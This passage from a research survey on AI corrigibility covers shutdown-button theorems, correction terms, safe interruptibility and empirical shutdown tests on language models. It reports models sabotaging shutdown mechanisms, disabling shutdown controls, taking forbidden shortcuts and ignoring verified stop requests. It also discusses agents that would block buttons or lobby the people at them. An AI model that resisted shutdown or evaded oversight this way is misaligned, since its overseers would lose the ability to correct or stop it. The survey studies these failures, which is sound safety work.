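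Hudson's agent can also check its predictions about refusal against experience, which Holtman's agent can't do because it never ignores an update. But *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* says that developers have to let Hudson's agent refuse some updates during training so that it can learn what happens when it does, although refusals might become rarer over time. People would have to tolerate an agent that sometimes ignores them, at a stage when they may have good reasons to correct it.

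Holtman's agent handles offers to remove its safety layer better than Hudson's does. It refused small bribes to delete its correction term because it expected its successor to waste some production on lobbying. Suppose someone offers Hudson's agent one car for changing its goal from G_C back to the original baseline. The agent already predicts its future as if it will act like a baseline maximizer, so the change affects nothing else in its calculation, and the car is worth 2. It accepts, and from then on it refuses updates. The theorem on goal tampering doesn't rule this out, because the agent makes the change for the car, not the new goal. The penalty in the extension would prevent it if designers had listed this kind of self-modification as a forbidden action.

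## Impossibility theorems and what they rule out

Holtman and Hudson both describe agents that maximize a reward and still accept correction, but several theorems seem to suggest that such agents are impossible, or at least very hard to build. Thornley published three of these theorems in 2024 with his restatement of the shutdown problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims that no single reward can meet all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. These results depend on their premises, so it matters which premises Holtman and Hudson reject.

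### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems concern an agent's preferences between trajectories, which are complete histories of states and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, block it or try to press it. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. For example, the probability might be 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it blocks it and 90% if it tries to press it. The theorem has six conditions, which Thorstad restates:

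1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has. Thornley calls this option set independence.
2. Its preferences are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it likes better.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between two lotteries that it is indifferent between.
5. It uses backward induction, which means that it values an action by predicting what it would do afterwards.
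6. It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Let U be the future that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the future it expects after a press. The proof then takes three steps:

1. All three actions leave the agent with the same later options, and it doesn't care which of the three it took. It can therefore expect U without a press and P after one, whatever it does now.
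2. By backward induction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5P + 0.5U, and blocking it is worth 0.1P + 0.9U.
3. Blocking moves 40% of the probability from P to U. If the agent prefers U, it blocks the button. If it prefers P, it presses the button, for the same reason.

An agent with no preference between U and P would have no reason to do either. The Second Theorem shows that this can rarely happen. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life S and a long life L. The agent prefers any improvement on L, call it L⁺, to L. Since it values S exactly as much as L, it also prefers L⁺ to S.

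Thornley gives the example of an agent that always prefers to discover more facts. It can discover between zero and five facts, whether its life is short or long. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

Tampering with the shutdown button usually takes resources, which might discourage it. The Third Theorem concerns agents that would accept less utility now for more later in at least one case. Under its conditions, such agents will sometimes give up utility to prevent or cause a later press of the button, and more patient agents will give up more. Useful agents need some patience, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and preventing tampering.

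Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop. A request would give it evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that respected people's wishes would also care whether it had defied a request, and caring about that violates the sixth condition. This is a good reply for agents that already have such values, but a safety layer has to work on any baseline utility function, including one that counts only paperclips. Thornley also doubts that designers could reliably train an aversion to tampering, because tampering is a complicated idea and they can't check what an agent has learned.

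### Why exact indifference is fragile

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares exact indifference to "a knife edge". In the endless car factory, Holtman's correction term makes a press worth 200, the same as no press. If the agent underestimated the correction by 5, a press at the end of the current step would leave it with only 195. Preventing the press would gain it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it would give up two petrol cars, worth 4, to do so. If it overestimated the correction by 5, it would give up two petrol cars to cause the press.

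The correction term adjusts as circumstances change, but it keeps the agent on this edge only if the agent accurately estimates both values in the correction.

Side benefits are a problem even for an agent that makes no mistakes. Suppose blocking the button saves a hundredth of a car, worth 0.02. The agent then expects 200.02 if it blocks the button and 200 if it doesn't, so it blocks the button. Any benefit, however small, is enough, because the agent has nothing to weigh against it. The 1% gain in Holtman's button test had this effect. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the agent's actions affect only the probability of a press.

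Thornley says that a correction term of Armstrong's kind violates option set independence, as the factory can illustrate. With only the usual assembly line, the agent ranks a press equally with making ten petrol cars per step, since both are worth 200. If it could also switch to a line that makes twenty, the bonus would rise to 400, the deduction would stay at 100, and a press would be worth 100 + 300 = 400. The agent would then rank a press above making ten cars per step, although neither future has changed.

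This does no harm in itself. Without a press, the agent would use the better line and earn 400 as well, so it still has no reason to touch the button. Its choices before a press are also consistent, because they match those of a baseline maximizer. Thornley thought the approach showed some promise but pointed to the failures that Soares and colleagues found in 2015.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

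Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. He wants to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another when it reliably chooses that option. An agent without a preference chooses at random.

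No utility function can describe these preferences. Let X be a short life, Y a long life in which the factory makes 100 cars, and Y⁺ an equally long life in which it makes 110. The agent has no preference between X and Y or between X and Y⁺, but it prefers Y⁺ to Y. A utility function would need u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y⁺), which imply u(Y) = u(Y⁺), but it would also need u(Y⁺) > u(Y). A safety layer returns a utility function, so it can't produce an agent like this. Thornley instead starts from a pattern of choices that designers could train, which also means they don't have to write a precise utility function into a trained agent.

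Without a preference between different lengths, the agent has no reason to pay for a different chance of each. Thornley compares this to a prize wheel at an ice cream shop. If you have no favorite among the flavors, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He calls this property Neutrality and illustrates it with a paperclip maker:

| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
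|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each time of shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't choose at random, because both actions leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley expects the actions in every choice a competent agent makes to leave both chances open, since the agent should never completely rule out a possible time of shutdown.

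Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for an early shutdown and the other for a late one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent calculates its expected utility for each possible length of life and adds the results, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn 1 dollar now or 3 dollars later, but will miss the 3 dollars if people shut it down first. If designers use the same utility scale for every length, then adding the results for early and late shutdown gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first option and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

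At this point the agent looks much more like a utility maximizer. Thornley says it acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, and that its preferences are complete in deployment. Holtman's agent is similar in this respect, but it assumes that the shutdown button will never be pressed, whereas Thornley's prepares for shutdown at every possible time.

### Objections to POST

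Hudson, like Soares and colleagues before him, raised the concern that an agent may create new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that an agent can easily make perfect copies of itself, which would also be neutral. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then face its own problem of getting that agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. This reply works better for copies than for simpler machines, because the agent in the earlier construction project only had to leave a stop function out of its machines' control software.

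Hudson limits corrigibility to designated channels because indifference to every kind of shutdown would be dangerous, and that reason also counts against POST. Holtman's agent, however, still has a reason to avoid a factory fire, because its correction term cancels only its interest in whether the button is pressed.

An agent can also block its own shutdown for the sake of unrelated benefits. Thornley describes a paperclip maker that builds its factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He regards this as accidental resistance and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

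Another problem arises when an agent treats how long it survives as evidence. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists and survives would conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip when shut down early and 3 when shut down late. If it resists, it makes 0 when shut down early and 10 when shut down late, so Neutrality doesn't forbid resistance. Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put little effort into resisting and rarely succeed.

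That answer doesn't cover every case. In the 2015 agent's coin toss, the arm presses the button after tails. Suppose the prize of 10 arrives only if the agent is still running after the toss. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected score is 0 given an early shutdown and 5 given a late one. With the arm, the expected score given a late shutdown rises to almost 10, because a late shutdown then nearly always means the coin landed heads. An agent with Neutrality+ would build the arm if doing so took few enough resources.

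Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a small grid for two time steps, but can extend the game to five by stepping on a button. Standard training often teaches it to extend the game and collect both coins. A neutral agent extends it only half the time, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the extra time is valuable enough. This is a disadvantage if people would approve of the extension, but if they wouldn't, the agent collects fewer coins because it lets them decide when it stops.

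### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi considers finite environments in which an agent may see only part of the state and maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. The environments in the proposition have three special features:

- An action called OFF puts the agent into a permanent state with zero reward.
- An action called REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as the highest genuine reward.
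- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the agent's reward function gives them positive scores.

By the proposition, no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of this kind. The proof has one part for each feature. First, OFF earns nothing, so an agent that can still earn a positive reward doesn't choose it. Second, REWIRE is worth more than any other option. If the best genuine reward in the car factory is 20 per step, the constant could be 41, worth 41/(1 − 0.9) = 410 instead of 200. Third, an environment can have a very valuable resource behind a catastrophic state, so the agent's best plan leads through the catastrophe.

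The first part doesn't show that the agent resists correction. OFF is the agent's own action, and nobody in the proof asks the agent to shut down. An agent that didn't take OFF until people ordered it to would satisfy desideratum 3. The third part describes a serious danger, but the fault is in the baseline, which desideratum 5 requires the agent to pursue. Holtman and Hudson don't claim to repair a bad baseline.

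The proposition therefore depends mainly on REWIRE, and on the premise that the agent counts rewired rewards as rewards. Holtman rejects this premise. His agent scores the future by its current reward function, so a rewired signal of 41 per step adds nothing to the value of the cars. Nayebi assumes a discount factor between zero and one, but Hudson's agent has a discount factor of zero. REWIRE changes only later rewards, which Hudson's agent doesn't value. The proposition does apply to patient agents that value whatever reward signal they receive.

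### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi proposes replacing the single goal with five utilities. The setting is an off-switch game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The person replies only if the assistant waits. Each utility has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that safety outweighs the task. The weights below satisfy the conditions if the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and any breach of caution scores −1.

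| Utility | What it rewards | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 44 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 43 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| Caution | Preserving the ability to pursue a range of other goals | −1 or 0 | 21 |
| Task | Achieving the ordinary goal | −10 to 10 | 1 |

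An assistant that waits for approval but lies, breaches caution and does its task as badly as possible scores 44 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −9. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores at most −44 + 22 + 10 = −12, so waiting always scores higher, however valuable the task.

Nayebi's first theorem is that the best assistant in the one-round game always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues its task. If the person replies OFF, the rules of the game shut the assistant down, so the theorem assumes obedience at that point. The assistant also departs further from its baseline than Holtman's or Hudson's does, because it never acts without approval. It chooses whichever permitted true message best serves its task, so a car-factory assistant might still mention low prices and omit exhaust fumes unless its caution utility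 penalized that message.

The second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. With the weights above, the probability of a safety failure is at most 5/3 × (planning error + 4 × model error). For example, a planning error of 0.02 and a model error of 0.01 give a limit of 10%. Nayebi describes the model error in the abstract as a mean-squared error, but the proof requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A model with a small average error could still be badly wrong in the rare case where an assistant has a chance to disable its switch.

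The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents. It meets desideratum 4 by requiring every new agent to inherit the same five utilities. The proof also requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. This requirement and the required order of the weights can both be met only if the discount factor is below 0.1, meaning that a reward one round away counts for less than a tenth of its value. The upper bound on the probability of failure then grows more than tenfold with each round, and soon exceeds 100% unless the errors are tiny. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to extend the result to agents that discount future rewards less.

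Separate utilities don't remove the problem with REWIRE either. The assistant still maximizes the discounted sum of one number per round, so a large enough reward after rewiring would give it an incentive to rewire. Nayebi would prevent this by hard-wiring the five utilities so that the assistant can't change them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* favors, in its title, a stricter kind of priority in which no amount of a less important good can outweigh a more important one.

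Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, using one example in each direction:

- **Corrigible but harmful.** The task is worth −2 to people and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant waits and tells the truth, but a careless person always approves. The result is −2.
- **Beneficial but not corrigible.** The task is worth slightly more than zero and shutdown is worth zero. The assistant disables its switch and does the task without asking. People benefit, but they have lost control.

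To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

Nayebi also considers agents that an adversary has modified, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if some other program finishes running, and otherwise stays idle. A perfect safety test would reveal whether that program ever finishes, which no general method can do. An efficient test is possible over a limited number of steps. The result also doesn't rule out a proof about a particular design, such as Holtman's.

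### Which premises the constructions reject

| Result | Holtman's agents | Hudson's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's First Theorem | Have no preference between a press and no press, so the theorem gives them no reason to tamper | Scores its actions as if it would refuse an update, although it accepts |
| Thornley's Second Theorem | Violate option set independence, because the bonus depends on what they could have earned | Receives its reward for choices, not for the outcomes that the theorem compares |
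| Thornley's Third Theorem | Are patient about cars but have nothing to gain by paying to move a press | Has a discount factor of zero, with future rewards built into the score for its present action |
| Nayebi's no-go proposition | Score rewired rewards by their current function | Gains nothing from changes to later rewards |

The table describes Holtman's 2020 correction term. His 2021 design behaves the same way but violates a different premise, backward induction as Thornley defines it. The 2021 agent plans for a future in which its goal never changes, even when it has good evidence that people will change that goal. Hudson's agent violates the same premise when it predicts refusals that it won't carry out.

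None of these results contradicts Holtman's or Hudson's proofs. Thornley presents his theorems as a guide to which conditions a designer might violate, and the two constructions violate some that he chose to keep. He thought that an agent without backward induction could hardly be useful, because it wouldn't think even one step ahead. That argument doesn't apply to Holtman's 2021 agent, which plans many steps ahead and is wrong about only one thing. Nayebi's proposition mostly concerns agents that can take control of their own reward signal, which is a different problem.

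### Whether the problem is solved

Holtman says the failed 2015 attempt created a myth that corrigibility is extremely difficult. His best argument is his own construction, which replaces the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one, so that fairly ordinary mathematics is enough to prove that the agent obeys a button press. The 2015 failure shows only that the formula used then was wrong. Holtman regards the remaining risks as a reason to add further layers of protection.

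Writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where most of the people who wrote the 2015 paper worked, still call corrigibility hard. Their best argument is that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to resist correction, so designers have to remove a reason that keeps returning in new forms. This has happened with the correction terms, where the problem appeared first as bets with the button, then as virtual self-sabotage, and then as lobbying over an imagined attack. An agent more capable than its designers could find other ways to resist that nobody has simulated.

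The two sides also mean different things by corrigibility, since Holtman's claim concerns a stop button and MIRI's idea is broader. But even for the button, Holtman's and Hudson's claims both depend on the agent losing something if it tampers. Thornley states this condition explicitly as Resisting Shutdown is Costly. He thinks it holds in almost all situations, because resources used to resist shutdown can't also go toward the agent's goal. An exception is a factory that blocks its button with cars it had to park somewhere anyway, and none of the three designs would make it move the cars.

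## Applying the layer to learned agents

The agents in Holtman's simulations have the exact value of every future, while a learned agent only has estimates. An error in the correction term restores the agent's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. In the earlier example, continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, so the correct term is 6. If the agent receives 8 instead, a press is worth 4 + 8 = 12, and the agent will give up as much as 2 units of utility to cause one. If the term is too low, the agent will give up utility to prevent one.

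The general rule follows from the formula for the correction. Let V_N and V_S be the true values of continuing and shutting down, and let a hat mark an estimate. After a press the agent gets

$$V_S+\hat V_N-\hat V_S=V_N+e,\qquad e=(\hat V_N-V_N)-(\hat V_S-V_S)$$

An action that raises the chance of a press by Δq is then worth e × Δq to the agent. If e is 2, raising the chance from 50% to 60% is worth 0.2. Overestimating both values by the same amount does no harm, because the errors cancel. Designers can also tolerate an error of 2 if every way of influencing the press requires the agent to give up more than 2 units of utility. That is hard to guarantee, since one misleading sentence may be enough to influence the people at the button.

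An agent that used the same estimates for its plans and for the correction would not act on the error. It would expect a press to be worth V̂_S + V̂_N − V̂_S, which is V̂_N, and would stay indifferent. The error starts to matter when the two sets of estimates differ, for example because a separate program calculates the correction. This can also happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards it receives and, after enough presses that yielded 12, comes to expect 12 from a press.

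Hudson's design is less sensitive to this kind of error. The reward for accepting an update is the same estimate as the reward for refusing it, plus a bonus, so no error in the estimate can make refusing look better. Errors can still change the agent's other behavior. If the robot in the earlier example estimated the direct route at 20 instead of 26.1, it would take the detour, worth 21.2, and disable the shutdown tile.

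### Errors that the agent selects for

Maximizing makes estimation errors worse. Suppose the factory agent compares a thousand plans, each truly worth about 200, and misjudges the value of each by a random amount. It picks the plan with the highest estimate, which it has very probably overrated badly. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect world model has an incentive to find and exploit the places where its predictions are weakest.

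The bonus in his correction term is especially prone to overestimation, because the agent never carries out the plan that the bonus is based on and so never finds out if it overrated that plan.

As a safeguard, Holtman has the agent estimate how uncertain each prediction is and lower the utility of actions with very uncertain results. For instance, the agent might count an unfamiliar plan with an estimated utility of 230 and a possible error of 50 as 180, and so choose a familiar plan that counts as 195. This only helps if the agent can tell which of its predictions are unreliable. Holtman expects his layer to make learning agents safer too if the way they estimate probabilities meets some constraints, but his proofs cover an agent that knows the exact probabilities.

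In Hudson's version, the estimates come from the critic, which predicts rewards. The actor, which chooses actions, has access to the same information, so Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs. But training a critic for accuracy can reward it for steering the actor. Suppose one plan yields a reward of 100 or 0 with equal probability, and another always yields 40. If the critic predicts the first plan's expected reward of 50, the actor chooses that plan and the prediction is always off by 50. If the critic predicts 30 instead, the actor chooses the second plan, for which the critic's prediction of 40 is exactly right.

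To remove this incentive, Hudson suggests making two critics compete in a zero-sum game. A critic then gains nothing by steering the actor toward something easy to predict, because the other critic could predict it just as easily. Hudson's design already gives rewards early, which deals with an actor that tries to raise its scores by altering the critic.

### A layer on the learning rule

Designers can also leave the utility function alone and change how the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody meant to teach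 it.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. The agent chooses an action as usual, but an override replaces it with one from an interruption policy, such as "stop moving". If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s becomes

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

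Here I(s) is the probability that situation s calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the override then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behavior that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

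Whether an agent manages this can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a). After each step, they move one entry toward a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

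Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if an override makes the agent do something else there. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, including one an override has imposed.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with an agent whose discount factor is 0.5. It can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or follow a route through a second location and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. People interrupt it in the second location at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing, so the route is worth less than 1.75. A Sarsa agent learns this lower value and avoids the location where people can interrupt it. A Q-learning agent still values the route at 2, so it keeps using the route and people can keep interrupting it.

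A small change makes Sarsa safe. After an interruption, the target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the override imposed. The agent then plans as if it won't be interrupted again, so, like Holtman's factory agent, it doesn't prepare for an interruption it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night and ought to put its work in order first. They think such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

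The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. An override that always worked could prevent this exploration, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

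The result also assumes that the agent has no power over the override. Orseau and Armstrong make I and θ part of the agent's machinery, outside the environment that its actions can change. If shutdown instead happens in the environment, as when a person carries the robot indoors, Q-learning will learn from it. They also assume that the reward function is correct, so their override lets people stop a bad sequence of actions but not replace a bad goal.

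"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends a weaker form of the result to an idealized agent that no real computer could run, but which can learn to act well in every deterministic computable environment. This is a good answer to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent will always resist interruption. The paper leaves open whether the same can be done for policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly instead of estimating a table of values. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

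### Whether training produces a maximizer

Holtman's layer transforms a utility function, so it applies only to agents that have one. Designers can build such an agent by combining a learned world model with a written goal and a procedure that searches for the best plan. Systems that start out with a different design might also come to resemble such an agent. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies that waste resources, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes frontier language models as becoming "more capable and coherent agents".

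For the layer to work, the utility function has to predict what the agent will do in new situations, especially when somebody is about to press the button. Not every function that fits the agent's behavior can do this. For example, a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else would describe almost any system as a maximizer, but it makes no predictions, so it gives designers nothing useful to transform.

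Training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will adopt that reward as its goal. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose developers train a factory agent on a reward with a perfect correction term, but press the button in only one practice run in a thousand. An agent that only wants to make petrol cars scores almost as well as one that has learned the correction, so training barely distinguishes between them. Even a large reward may fail to shape behavior, as in Hudson's shutdown task.

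Hudson argues that training on the transformed reward would probably still lead to corrigible behavior in a system that doesn't really maximize anything. Accepting an update always earns more reward than refusing it, and training never reinforces giving something up to avoid one. The argument is convincing for situations like those in training. Hudson also suggests that caring only about the present reward may be the default for a neural network, and that long-term goals would need a training signal to develop. But developers who train models on tasks with many steps may well be supplying that signal.

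Carey and Everitt's behavioral criteria avoid the question. *Human Control* points out that they are easier to test because they don't require looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximizes utility.

### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, and that OpenAI's o3 did so frequently. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requests one problem at a time and has to submit its answers at the end. Its third request returns a message that the next request will shut the machine down, so if the model obeys and carries on, it can't finish its task.

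The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around the file system.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
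| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind concludes that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the models were trying to complete what they interpreted as their main task. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and they worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them.

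A commenter on the post objected to this explanation, arguing that a model blocking a shutdown to finish its maths problems is following the reasoning that worries people, and that clear instructions merely outweigh it. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow version of that reasoning, tied to the task, and are no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter is right about the theory, since Omohundro's argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. But the experiment can't show how strong the reasoning would be with a goal that the instructions didn't supply.

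*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks that were meant to have clear instructions and not be obvious tests. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The overall rate doesn't measure shutdown resistance alone, because the shortcuts included taking cloud credits from another team as well as disabling shutdown controls to save a training run.

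The experiment varied one condition at a time. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When policy permitted the shortcut, the shortcut rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut didn't help with the task than if it did. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding an existential threat lowered it by only half a percentage point. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on blocked tasks, a policy reminder cut the number of shortcuts from 13 to 4 in 18 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

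Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *ShutdownMod*, on seven models from different developers. They took recordings of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's digital signature, much as Holtman's agent checks messages from its operations center. They tested each model on 150 tasks or sessions, using six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 tests.

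Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on repairing software, 3.6% based on command-line tasks and 1.4% based on real developers' conversations. The rate depended heavily on the model and on whether it could check who had sent the request. In a separate test, the researchers hid a fake request in the data for a command-line task, which the model was supposed to ignore. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

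| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

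A model that refuses to stop may be sensibly cautious if it has no signature check. Fable 5 is the clearest case, since it ignored many genuine requests without a check but none with one. But suspicion doesn't explain the 61% of non-compliant responses, in the tests based on developers' conversations, that came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they were nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because of a token limit, it treated the limit as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

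### What a maximizer would have done

An agent that cared only about finishing its task would resist shutdown whenever that helped it finish. Some of the results fit this. Models took more shortcuts when they had no other way to succeed, and in all three of Biyani and colleagues' datasets they resisted least when the message said that the task had been cancelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro never resisted once it had submitted its answers. If it had a drive to survive for its own sake, it should still have resisted then. Such a drive also wouldn't explain why models deceive people to protect other AI models from shutdown, as *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported.

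Other results don't fit. With the official route blocked, a pure task maximizer would take the shortcut whenever it could, but the models took it in only 37 of 210 runs. An agent that weighed its task against the rules on a single scale should also break the rules more often when the task is critical. The models didn't, although they took so few shortcuts that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

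These results are consistent with the utility-maximizer model, because a utility function that also gives weight to instructions could produce them. Telling a model that shutdown takes precedence would then change how it ranks outcomes, much as specifying U_S does. But nobody has written down such a function for these models or measured it well enough to calculate a correction from it. None of the three studies involved training a model with a correction term or a transformed reward, so they don't show whether a safety layer would work on a learned model.

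Their goals were also ordinary tasks given in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model pursuing a misaligned goal from its training might resist more. Thorstad thinks the empirical argument needs substantially more evidence before it supports the claim that an agent would be hard to shut down when its actions threatened an existential catastrophe. An unfinished coding job is a far less serious situation.

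Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect an agent that keeps people from asking for a shutdown, so it would have given Holtman's lobbying factory agent a perfect score.
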